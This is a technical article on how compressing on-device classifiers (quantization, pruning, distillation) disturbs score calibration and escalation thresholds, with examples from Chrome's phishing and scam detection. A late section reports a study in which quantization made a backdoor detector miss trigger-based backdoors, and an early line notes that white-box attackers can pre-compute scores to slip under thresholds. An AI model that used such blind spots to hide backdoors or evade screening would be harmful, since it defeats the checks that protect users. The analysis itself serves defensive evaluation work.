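# Setting Escalation Thresholds from the Scores of Compressed On-Device Models

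## How an on-device score decides what gets escalated

An on-device classifier is a machine-learning model that runs on a phone, laptop or other personal device and sorts items such as messages, images or web pages into categories. Running the model locally keeps most private content off the network and gives quick answers, but the device limits the model's size. Developers therefore often use the small model only to decide whether an item needs a closer look. If it does, the device escalates the item, which means sending it to a larger model on a server, or to a person, for the consequential decision.

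The classifier gives each item a score between 0 and 1, which its operators read as the estimated chance that the item is harmful, and the device escalates any item that scores at or above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 is meant to give a second look to anything with at least a one-in-five chance of being harmful. It works as intended only while a score of 0.2 corresponds to that chance. Compressing the model to fit the device can upset this correspondence, and so can a change in the kinds of items that arrive after release. A white-box attacker, who holds the model's weights, can also undermine the policy by computing the score of any input before sending it.

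### From input to risk tier

Take a phone app that screens incoming messages for fraud. The app turns the text of a message into numbers, the classifier passes those numbers through its layers, and the last layer produces a single unbounded number called the logit, *z*. A fixed formula converts the logit into the score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large negative logits give scores near 0, and large positive ones give scores near 1. A message with a higher logit than another always has a higher score too.

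The app has two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.8, which create three risk tiers. It takes no action on messages that score below 0.2, sends those that score from 0.2 up to 0.8 to a server model for a check, and sends those at 0.8 or above to a human reviewer. On the logit scale, the thresholds are about −1.39 and +1.39. A message with a logit of −1.5 scores 0.18 and stays on the phone, while one with a logit of −1.3 scores 0.21 and goes to the server.

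If a harmless message scores above the lower threshold of 0.2, the server does some unnecessary work but can still clear it, whereas no later stage checks a harmful message that scores below 0.2. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful messages that score too low to be escalated, therefore depends entirely on the small model and the lower threshold.

Chrome's phishing detector works on the same principle. When one of a page's visual scores crosses its threshold, the browser sends data about the page to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and shows a warning only if the heavier classification there finds phishing. Daniel Rubery explained this in reply to *How visual model in client-side detection works?* (Hoang Nguyen Dai, 2025), a question to the developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. Rubery described the models in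 the browser as "high-recall and computationally cheaper", meaning that they should miss little but may raise many false alarms, which the server then filters out.

Research on model cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one, often uses a different rule. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) describes the common strategy as escalating an input when the small model's confidence, the probability it gives to its preferred answer, falls below a preset level. With two classes, a confidence below 0.8 means a score between 0.2 and 0.8, which is the message app's middle tier. The app also escalates confident predictions of harm, which the confidence rule would not.

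Phones have limited memory and energy and need to respond quickly, so developers usually compress the classifier. Quantization stores the weights, and often the intermediate values, with fewer bits. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of replacing 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, which cuts the storage for weights to a quarter. Pruning removes weights, attention heads or layers from a trained network, and distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher.

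### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the messages it scores 0.2 are harmful. Formally, for every score *s*, the probability that a message with that score is harmful equals *s*.

Much of the literature instead states this condition for confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen class. Xia and colleagues, for example, describe a well-calibrated model as one that is correct 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. If a message has a harm score of 0.05, the model chooses "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95.

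A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The analyst groups labelled items into bins by score, then plots the share of harmful items in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated model produces points along the diagonal. A point above the diagonal marks a range where items are harmful more often than their scores suggest, so a threshold there lets too much through. Points below it mean exaggerated scores and wasted escalations. (In a diagram of confidence against accuracy, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, which Xia and colleagues found in both of their main image classifiers before any quantization.)

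The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between the average score and the share of harmful items, weight it by the fraction of all items in the bin, and add up the results. Suppose the message app's developers label 20 messages and sort them into three bins:

| Score range | Messages | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap | Weight × gap |
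|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 6 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.08, so the scores are off by an average of eight percentage points, weighted by bin size. In this sample, low scores understate harm and high scores overstate it, but the ECE does not show the direction of these errors.

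Huang defines ECE using confidence and accuracy, as most papers do, and that version can miss errors that matter for escalation. Suppose a model scores 100 messages at 0.1, of which 20 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.9, all of them harmful. Its confidence is 0.9 on every message. It is right on 80 of the first group and all 100 of the second, so its accuracy is also 0.9 and its confidence-based ECE is zero. Yet the harm scores are wrong by 0.1 in both groups, and the low-scoring messages are harmful twice as often as their score implies. Anyone using a published ECE therefore needs to check whether it was calculated from confidence or from harm scores.

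The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Lower is better. If every message in the table has exactly its bin's average score, the Brier score is 0.202. Miscalibration, the weighted average of the squared gaps, accounts for 0.0095 of that. The other 0.1925 arises because harmful and harmless messages share the same scores, and changing the three scores would not remove it. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by better separating harmful messages from harmless ones, even if its calibration stays the same.

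### The same ranking with different scores

Discrimination measures that separation, or how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Two versions of the message classifier discriminate equally well but are calibrated differently, because version B's logit for each message is 1 lower than version A's.

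| Message | Harmful? | Score from A | Tier under A | Score from B | Tier under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.05 | No action | 0.02 | No action |
| 2 | No | 0.12 | No action | 0.05 | No action |
| 3 | Yes | 0.27 | Server check | 0.12 | No action |
| 4 | No | 0.50 | Server check | 0.27 | Server check |
| 5 | Yes | 0.73 | Server check | 0.50 | Server check |
| 6 | Yes | 0.88 | Human review | 0.73 | Server check |

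Both versions rank the messages identically. Each scores the harmful message higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, so each has an AUROC of 0.89. Comparing AUROC alone would not reveal that the versions perform differently when the thresholds are fixed at 0.2 and 0.8. At those thresholds, version A misses none of the three harmful messages, while version B misses one and sends no messages to the human reviewer.

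A model can also be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between classes. Huang describes a model that ignores its input and assigns every class the same probability. If the classes are equally common, this model is perfectly calibrated but useless. Similarly, if 1% of messages in the message app are harmful, a model that scores every message 0.01 has an ECE of zero but never escalates anything.

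Moving version B's thresholds to 0.084 and 0.60 would send all six messages to the same tiers as version A. An operator who has labelled data and resets the thresholds for every model can therefore tolerate poor calibration. Conformal prediction sets thresholds this way, using ranked calibration scores, and adds a guaranteed bound on the error rate. Calibration becomes necessary when one threshold has to work for several models, or when the operator derives the threshold from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, since that calculation treats the score as a probability. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, is a common way to restore calibration.

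Chrome's phishing detector has used both a fixed threshold and thresholds that change with the model. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, studied the browser's code over three years and found that, until September 2020, the model that reads page content had a threshold of 0.5 written into the program. After that, Chrome downloaded a threshold along with each model. The values they observed were about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. It would be a mistake to read the drop from 0.9 to 0.2 as a decision by Google to become far more cautious, because the range of scores changed with the model too. (The study also describes a score above the threshold as enough to produce a warning. Rubery's later account, in which the server always has to confirm, is the better guide to the current design.)

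### A good average can hide a bad threshold

ECE weights each bin by its size, and most messages score far from any threshold. Suppose the app scores 10,000 messages and gives 9,600 of them 0.005. Of these, 48 (0.5%) are harmful, which matches the score. Another 200 score 0.15, just under the lower threshold, but 80 of them (40%) are harmful. The last 200 average 0.60, and 120 (60%) are harmful, which matches their average score.

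The only miscalibrated group makes up 2% of the messages and has a gap of 0.25, so the ECE is very low, at 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. But 128 of the 248 harmful messages score below 0.2, a miss rate of 52%. If the middle group had been scored at its true rate of 0.40, the server would have checked all 200 of its messages and the miss rate would have been 19%.

A much larger ECE can be harmless. If the app gave the 9,600 ordinary messages a score of 0.05 instead of 0.005, and scored the other two groups correctly, its ECE would rise to about 0.043, but none of those messages would change tier.

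Bin width affects what a developer can see. Bins of width 0.1 isolate the 200 problem messages, and the reliability diagram shows a point far above the diagonal. With three wide bins, those messages are mixed with 9,600 others in the lowest bin, which shows an average score of 0.8% against a harm rate of 1.3%. But narrow bins each hold few labelled examples, which makes their observed harm rates less reliable. If the true rate in a bin is 20% and the developers have labelled only 20 messages there, the observed rate could easily be 10% or 30%. To check an escalation threshold well, developers need many labelled messages with scores just above and just below it, usually more than a random sample will supply.

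### Chrome's scam detection

Google's scam detection for Chrome, which is separate from the phishing detector, shows that a two-stage design need not start with a score. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes the version that Google launched in May 2025 with Chrome 137. The system first targeted pages that imitate a security alert and urge the visitor to pay for fake technical support.

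When a page showed certain behaviour typical of these scams, such as using the browser function that locks the keyboard, Chrome ran Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for devices. The model extracted signals from the page's contents, such as the page's intent. If the user had opted in to Enhanced Protection, Chrome's stricter security mode, Chrome then sent those signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site to reach a final verdict. Chrome showed a warning if the site was probably a scam.

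Speed was one reason to run the first stage on the device. Bawa and colleagues reported that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for Google's crawlers to find it. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and visitors a different one, but a model in the browser runs on the page the visitor sees.

Their description contains no calibrated score or threshold, but Chromium's (2017) list of feature switches, maintained since that year, now includes one that controls whether Chrome adds a "scam score" to the information from a scan. The entry does not show how Chrome computes the score, whether anyone has calibrated it, or what role it has in a verdict.

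In October 2026 Google moved the language model off the device for Enhanced Protection users. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Gemini model on Google's servers now analyses the page text, and that Safe Browsing still combines its output with other signals to reach the verdict. Google says Chrome sends the text only when a site shows high-confidence scam indicators, so a first-stage filter remains even though Gemini Nano no longer analyses the text.

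Google introduced two tiers of warning. Rijo (2026) reports in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* that a "suspicious" site gets a milder warning on a lower-confidence verdict, and a "dangerous" one gets the existing full-page red screen. The milder warning lets Google cover sites where the evidence is too weak to justify the red screen. Google has not published the thresholds between the tiers. Outsiders could still estimate a miss rate by visiting known scam pages and counting the warnings, but they would also need the scores and a representative sample of harmless pages to test calibration.

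## What quantization does to scores

Quantization replaces every weight in the classifier with a nearby value from a short list. Each replacement introduces a small error, and the errors accumulate in the logit. A message changes tier if the accumulated error moves its logit toward a threshold by more than the original distance between them.

### Rounding to a grid

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values and a 4-bit integer has 16. To store a weight *w* as an integer *q*, the quantizer divides it by a step size *Δ*, called the scale, rounds the result, and adds a fixed integer *k*, called the zero point:

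*q* = clip(round(*w* / *Δ*) + *k*)

Clipping moves any result outside the integer's range to the nearest end of that range. The model then works with an approximate weight:

*ŵ* = *Δ* × (*q* − *k*)

Weights are usually spread about evenly around zero, so quantizers often set *k* to 0 and choose *Δ* so that the largest weight just fits. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), a study of how training affects 4-bit rounding, uses this rule in its 8-bit test, where *Δ* is the largest absolute weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, *Δ* is 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 is then 24.68 steps. It rounds to 25 steps, or 0.125, an error of 0.0016. With 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so *Δ* is 0.0907. The same weight rounds to one step, or 0.0907, and the error is about 20 times larger.

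The zero point is useful for activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers, because these often lie mostly on one side of zero. If they range from −1.0 to 4.1, an 8-bit quantizer can use a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 50, so that −1.0 becomes 0 and 4.1 becomes 255.

Rounding moves a value within the range by at most half a step. But the largest value sets the step size for every value that shares its scale. A single weight of 6.35 in the example above would make the 8-bit steps ten times larger for all the others. Quantizers therefore often give each output channel of a layer, or each small group of weights, its own scale.

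Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured how much this choice matters for a 421-million-parameter classifier that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named answers. Quantizing to 4-bit weights with one scale for each weight matrix changed 76% of the classifier's decisions. Using one scale per channel reduced this to 9.6%, and using one for every 32 weights reduced it to 5.5%. Even a standard 8-bit conversion for ordinary processors changed 30% of decisions, though keeping one type of layer at full precision reduced that to 2.9%. Bit width alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's scores have moved.

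### From rounding error to score

The last layer of the message classifier multiplies each activation *a* by a weight and adds the products to get the logit. If rounding changes each weight by a small error *e*, the logit changes by the sum of the products *e* × *a*, plus the effect of any errors in the activations from earlier layers.

Rounding errors spread roughly evenly between −*Δ*/2 and *Δ*/2, which gives them a standard deviation of *Δ*/√12. If they are unrelated to each other, the error that the last layer's weights add to the logit has a standard deviation of

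σ = (*Δ*/√12) × √(sum of *a*²)

With 512 activations of typical size 1, the second factor is 22.6. The 8-bit scale of 0.005 then gives a σ of 0.03, and the 4-bit scale of 0.0907 gives 0.59. Earlier layers add their own errors, so developers have to measure the total. They can run the same messages through both versions of the model and take the standard deviation of the logit differences.

A message gets the same error every time, but the error varies from message to message because the activations vary. Part of the error can be common to all messages. If one activation is high for almost every message and the quantizer has rounded its weight down, almost every logit falls. The result resembles version B of the message classifier, whose logits were all 1 lower than version A's.

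Khan and Tiwari found such an offset in margins, the gaps between the logits of competing answers. Compression shifted the margins in one direction and did not shrink them towards zero. *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit arithmetic in the attention layers of language models, instead found narrower margins, even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly. Neither pattern is universal, so developers need to check the average error as well as its spread.

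A given logit error changes a score near 0.5 more than a score near zero. Adding 0.3 to the logit moves a score of 0.50 to 0.57 and a score of 0.20 to 0.25, but a score of 0.010 only to 0.013. Since most messages have scores near zero, the average change in score can look negligible even when scores near a threshold have moved a lot.

### Which messages cross the threshold

Suppose the error in the logit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the threshold is at logit 0. A message at logit 0.2 drops below the threshold if its error is less than −0.2, which happens about 25% of the time. For a message at a distance *d* above the threshold, the probability is

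P(drops below) = Φ(−*d*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A message at logit 1 would need an error of more than three standard deviations, which happens about once in 2,300 cases.

| Logit above threshold | Drops below if σ = 0.1 | Drops below if σ = 0.3 | Drops below if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 25% | 37% |
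| 0.5 | Almost never | 5% | 20% |
| 1.0 | Almost never | 0.04% | 5% |

The same calculation applies to the message app's lower threshold, at logit −1.39. With a σ of 0.3, a message at logit −1.19, which scores 0.23, has a 25% chance of falling below the threshold and not being sent to the server.

Messages just below the threshold are as likely to rise above it as messages just above are to drop below it, but the two movements rarely cancel. Noise can therefore increase misses and false alarms at the same time. Suppose 100 harmful messages lie 0.2 above the threshold and 60 lie 0.2 below it. About 25 drop and 15 rise, so the app misses ten more. Harmless messages usually become rarer as the logit increases. If 300 lie just above the threshold and 900 just below, about 75 drop and 225 rise, so the server makes 150 more unnecessary checks.

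An offset changes the odds much more. If the average error is −0.2 instead of 0, a message at logit 0.2 drops below the threshold half the time.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score language models' answers so that developers can select or reinforce the better ones. The paper measured how often 4-bit quantization reversed the order of two answers. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the reversals involved pairs whose original scores differed by less than 2σ. The formula's predictions were conservative, typically 20% to 45% above the observed reversal rates.

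Smaller models had a larger share of comparisons within 2σ. In one model family, the share was 24.9% for the version with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% for the version with 8 billion. An on-device classifier is likely to be at the fragile end of this range.

The formula was less reliable for general language models that Shewale and colleagues used as judges. One changed 37.6% of its decisions, compared with the 23.6% the formula predicted, because some reversals occurred at gaps of three to five σ. The good results for reward models may also overstate the formula's accuracy for escalation, because comparing two answers cancels any offset that affects both scores equally, while comparing one score with a fixed threshold does not.

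Other tests also found most changes close to the decision boundary. For the classifier that Khan and Tiwari studied, the full-precision margin alone predicted which decisions 4-bit rounding would change, with an AUROC of 0.91. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that, in one decision model, the 16.3% of questions with a confidence below 0.7 accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the number format. Decisions far from the boundary can still change, though they rarely do. One 4-bit version of that model changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original had a confidence of at least 0.9.

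Unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. One form of 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of the decisions Khan and Tiwari's classifier made on data like its training data, but 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the classifier did little better than chance. Degraded inputs have a similar effect, as *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) found for corrupted images.

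### Why accuracy hides the change

Xia and colleagues gave the first version of this account in 2021. They quantized four image classifiers, keeping activations at 8 bits while reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4. Low-confidence predictions changed first, and confident ones began to change only as the weights became coarser. Many of the low-confidence predictions were already wrong, so the error rate rose only slightly even though many predictions changed.

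If 100 two-class predictions each have a confidence of 0.55 and 55 are correct, quantization that reverses all of them makes 55 correct answers wrong and 45 wrong ones correct. Every decision changes, but the number of correct answers falls by only ten. Shewale and colleagues found an even closer balance in a reward model with one billion parameters. Quantization changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, and accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%.

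Accuracy is even less informative about an escalation threshold of 0.2. It is usually computed with a cutoff of 0.5, so a message whose score falls from 0.23 to 0.18 counts as "harmless" both before and after quantization. But the app stops sending the message to the server. If the original scores were calibrated, more than one in five such messages is harmful.

Xia and colleagues also identified a possible conflict between calibration and robustness. An overconfident model's logits lie farther from the decision boundary, so rounding changes fewer of its decisions. Training a model to be better calibrated might therefore make its accuracy more sensitive to quantization. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the networks they compared differed in architecture and training data as well as calibration. They did not expect the conflict to arise when a model is recalibrated after training,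 as with temperature scaling. They examined the models' probabilities and left the size of the noise in the logits to later work.

### Results for language models

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, reduced the weights of language models to 4 bits and tested them on six benchmarks of reading and common sense. They used two families, BLOOM and OPT, with models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, as well as Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, the results for the models with about seven billion parameters were:

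| Model | Confidence in correct answer, full precision | Same, 4-bit | Confidence in chosen answer, full precision | Same, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.2% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| OPT | 50.4% | 49.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Mistral | 61.1% | 59.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| LLaMA | 56.8% | 53.7% | 96.8% | 96.5% |

All four models assigned significantly less probability to the correct answer after quantization, even though their confidence in the answers they chose hardly changed. A harm classifier's score for a harmful item is the probability it assigns to the correct answer, so a similar drop would put more harmful items below the escalation threshold.

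Most of the drops in confidence were small, and there were none on some benchmarks. On XStory, a story-completion test, no model's confidence in the correct answer changed significantly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Mistral's confidence stayed at 71.4% while LLaMA's fell from 66.8% to 61.5%. Proskurina and colleagues report that calibration error generally rose. LLaMA's increased by about four points on HellaSwag, but the error fell by about three points on BoolQ for the smallest BLOOM and OPT models.

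In the same study, quantization also changed probabilities most where the original model was unsure. This is partly because the conversion from logits to probabilities is steepest in the middle of the range, so even equal noise in every logit would move the uncertain probabilities furthest.

Singh and Sajjad (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models at 4 and 8 bits on five datasets. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 1% to 4%, and confidence changed little. Calibration error often fell for Mistral but stayed level or rose for Qwen.

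There were large exceptions. The 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B lost 14% in accuracy and 13% in confidence when classifying online comments as toxic or not, the task that most resembles harm detection. Fewer bits did not always cause larger losses. The 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17% in accuracy on film reviews, a bigger drop than any that Singh and Sajjad singled out at 4 bits.

The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Both found small average effects with occasional large ones, and neither could predict from the model or the bit width where the large ones would occur. Both also measured calibration as an average over all predictions, which can hide an error at one threshold.

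### The quantization sample

The simplest quantizers round each weight to the nearest step. Others first run a set of examples, called the quantization sample, through the model. GPTQ, which Proskurina and colleagues used, works through the layers and chooses weights that keep each layer's output on the sample close to the original. The sample needs no labels. Papers often call both it and the calibration set "calibration data", but developers use the calibration set to adjust scores or set thresholds.

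Proskurina and colleagues calibrated the quantizer on 128 random passages of web text. Such a sample may contain few items near a threshold, and the quantizer then does little to preserve their scores. If 2% of the message app's traffic lies near the threshold, a random sample of 128 messages includes two or three such messages on average, and about one sample in 13 includes none.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tried choosing the sample deliberately. Their method, Doubt-Preserving Quantization, looks for examples on which the full-precision model is torn between two answers. It gives each candidate a doubt score:

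doubt = 1 − (probability of top answer − probability of second answer)

It then mixes the most doubtful candidates with ordinary text or questions and runs the quantizer as usual. Yang and colleagues compared 22 methods on eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks and 4-bit weights. The benchmark most similar to escalation was SQuAD2, in which a model judges whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

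| Quantization sample | Decisions that match the full-precision model | Average shift in share judged answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text (WikiText) | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Web text (C4) | 75.9% | 20.3 points |
| Random questions | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| 50% doubtful examples | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| 75% doubtful examples | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% doubtful examples | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

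Changing the sample altered about one decision in ten, with the same quantizer and number of bits. The mixture with 75% doubtful examples also reduced the deviation in accuracy near the boundary to 0.2125, from 0.4553 with WikiText. The advantage of exactly 75% is less certain, because mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% doubtful examples all performed about equally, and an isolated peak between them could partly reflect chance.

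The averages also include one severe failure. When Yang and colleagues excluded Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, the match rate for the 75% mixture rose from 85.0% to 93.6%. This implies that Llama-3.2-1B gave the same answer as its full-precision version on only about 24% of questions. A developer who looked only at the average could miss that most of a model's decisions had changed.

No sample was best on every measure. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the 75% mixture matched the original model on 81.8% of decisions, slightly below several alternatives. NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no sample, matched it on 86.4%. With a different quantizer, AWQ, encyclopedia text produced the best accuracy and calibration on SQuAD2, although the doubtful mixtures stayed slightly closer to the original model's decisions. Staying close to the original helps a developer who wants to keep an existing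 threshold, but a sample chosen for that purpose may not serve calibration against true labels, and vice versa.

### Whether the ranking survives

Quantization may change the level of the scores but preserve their ranking, in which case a developer only has to reset the threshold. Suppose the logits of harmless messages average −3 and those of harmful messages average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the AUROC only from 0.970 to 0.968, because most pairs of harmful and harmless messages have scores too far apart for the noise to reverse their order. The miss rate at a probability threshold of 0.2 rises from 5.6% to 5.9%. If quantization also lowers every logit by 0.5, the AUROC remains 0.968 but the miss rate rises to 10.9%. Resetting the threshold would correct for the offset but not for the noise.

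*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) offers limited support for this picture. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in a format with about 5 bits per weight, then used AUROC to measure how well the model's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones in four subjects. Arts ranked first in both formats, followed by history, geography and science, though the AUROC values differed by up to 0.04 between formats.

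A second measure, the M-ratio, gave completely different orders at 5 and 16 bits. It divides the sensitivity of the model's confidence by *d*′, which measures how well the model answers the questions. Arts had the lowest M-ratio at 5 bits, 0.61, and the highest at 16 bits, 1.54. Cacioli attributes the reversal to changes in *d*′, not to a loss of discrimination. But the M-ratio becomes unstable when *d*′ is below 0.5, as it was in three of the eight measurements. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that quantization reorganized the model's confidence.

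The stable AUROC order is also weak evidence. It comes from one model and covers only four subjects, and two rankings of four subjects would match by chance once in 24 times. It does not establish that individual items keep their rank. The offset that Khan and Tiwari measured is more direct evidence that score levels can shift, and the reversals that Shewale and colleagues counted show that items with similar scores do change order.

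### Detection thresholds set at full precision

In a study of backdoor detection, a fixed threshold failed after quantization. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, such as assigning any image with a small white square to one class. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, trained two image classifiers with this backdoor and tested five detection methods at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

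Neural Cleanse was the only method that found the backdoors at full precision. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to that class. It raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change, using a fixed cut-off of 2.0 on a scale based on the typical deviation from the median.

In the classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the backdoored class needed a change of size 215.6 at full precision, against a median of 282.1. The typical deviation was 15.4, so the class stood out clearly. At 4 bits its value was 222.9, the median was 246.1 and the typical deviation had grown to 33.9. The backdoored class was now less than one typical deviation below the median, and the detector missed it. A lower cut-off would not have helped, because quantization had also changed the ranking, and one clean class now had a smaller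 value, 189.5.

Quantization also cut that 4-bit model's accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. The other classifier, which recognized traffic signs, lost less than one percentage point at 4 bits, and Neural Cleanse still found its backdoor.

At 8 bits the detector failed on both classifiers, although their accuracy was unchanged and the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. For the CIFAR-10 model, every class had the same value, 27.9, so no threshold could separate them. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding left the search without useful gradients, the signals that guide it towards smaller changes. Because the detection method itself broke down, this result is little evidence of how far ordinary scores move at 8 bits. The study also used only one attack and one architecture, and the other four methods had already failed at full precision.

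Pandey and Ye recommend scanning for backdoors before quantization. That order works for a one-time inspection, but an escalation threshold applies to the scores the device produces. Developers therefore need to set it by running labelled messages through the quantized model, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends for thresholds with statistical guarantees. If they also run those messages through the full-precision model, they can count how many harmful ones quantization moved across the old threshold, and in which direction.

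## What pruning and distillation do to scores

Pruning and distillation, unlike quantization, usually involve further training, so they do more than add noise to the original scores. Compression can leave the model overconfident, with scores too close to 0 or 1, or underconfident, with scores too close to 0.5.

At a low threshold, such as the message app's lower threshold of 0.2, overconfidence causes the model to miss harmful messages, while underconfidence causes unnecessary checks. A calibrated model would give messages with a 25% chance of being harmful a logit of −1.10. If compression multiplies every logit by 1.5, these messages score 0.16 and fall below the threshold. If it divides every logit by 1.5, they score 0.32 and go to the server, but so do messages with only a 12% chance of being harmful, which now score 0.21.

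### Removing single weights

Pruning a weight sets it to zero. The 4-bit quantizer in the earlier example changed a weight of 0.1234 by 0.033, but pruning would change it by the full 0.1234. Developers therefore tend to remove the smallest weights and train the rest to compensate.

Two ways to produce a sparse network are iterative magnitude pruning and sparse training. Iterative magnitude pruning starts with a fully trained network, removes the smallest 20% of its weights, usually resets the others to values from early in training, and trains again. Each further round removes 20% of the remaining weights, leaving about 11% after ten rounds. Sparse training starts with a random selection of connections, so it never builds the full network, and periodically replaces the weakest connections with others that seem likely to reduce the error more.

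Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, found that sparse training made overconfidence worse. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its calibration error rose as they removed up to 95% of the weights, although its accuracy stayed close to the full network's. Beyond 95%, accuracy fell sharply, while calibration error first fell and then rose again.

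Their results for a second, smaller network point the other way. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, the standard sparse training method produced these results:

| Weights removed | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | Wide-ResNet-22-2 accuracy | Wide-ResNet-22-2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.0% | 0.0423 | 93.1% | 0.0319 |
| 90% | 93.8% | 0.0441 | 92.3% | 0.0272 |
| 95% | 93.2% | 0.0504 | 91.0% | 0.0235 |
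| 99% | 91.3% | 0.0571 | 83.8% | 0.0150 |

The smaller network became better calibrated as it became less accurate. Sparsity alone therefore does not determine whether calibration improves or worsens, even when the training method is the same.

Sparse networks can also be trained to be less overconfident than the standard method makes them. Lei and colleagues switched off a random subset of the remaining weights at each training step and averaged the networks from the last part of training. With 99% of the weights removed, this lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 0.0571 to 0.0298 and raised its accuracy to 92.4%. They attribute the original overconfidence to the missing connections, which leave training with fewer routes to a good solution.

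### Why pruned networks can be underconfident

*Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (Arora, Irto and colleagues, 2023) tests iterative magnitude pruning on networks trained with some labels deliberately shuffled. The first tests used artificial two-class data, for which the true probability of each class can be calculated. The full networks were overconfident, and near the boundary between the classes their probabilities were wrong by up to about 0.45. The best pruned networks were almost perfectly calibrated. Small networks that had never been pruned were too, so the improvement may come from having fewer weights rather than from pruning itself.

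On real images, pruning made calibration worse. The pruned networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.114 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.052 for the full networks. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.122 for the pruned networks and 0.101 for the full ones. The pruned networks were underconfident, while the full ones were overconfident.

The shuffled labels are a likely cause. Shuffling 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset leaves about 18% of them wrong, because some shuffled labels are correct by chance. A network that learned the resulting frequencies perfectly would assign only 82% confidence to an image whose true class was clear. The pruned networks were close to optimally calibrated when Arora and colleagues tested them against labels with the same noise.

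Labelling errors could have a similar effect on the message app. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. A model that is calibrated to their labels gives a message with a true chance of harm *p* the score

*s* = 0.1 + 0.8 × *p*

A score of 0.2 then corresponds to a true chance of 12.5%, so the app escalates more messages than its operator intended. If reviewers mislabelled 20% of messages, no message would score below 0.2 and the app would escalate everything.

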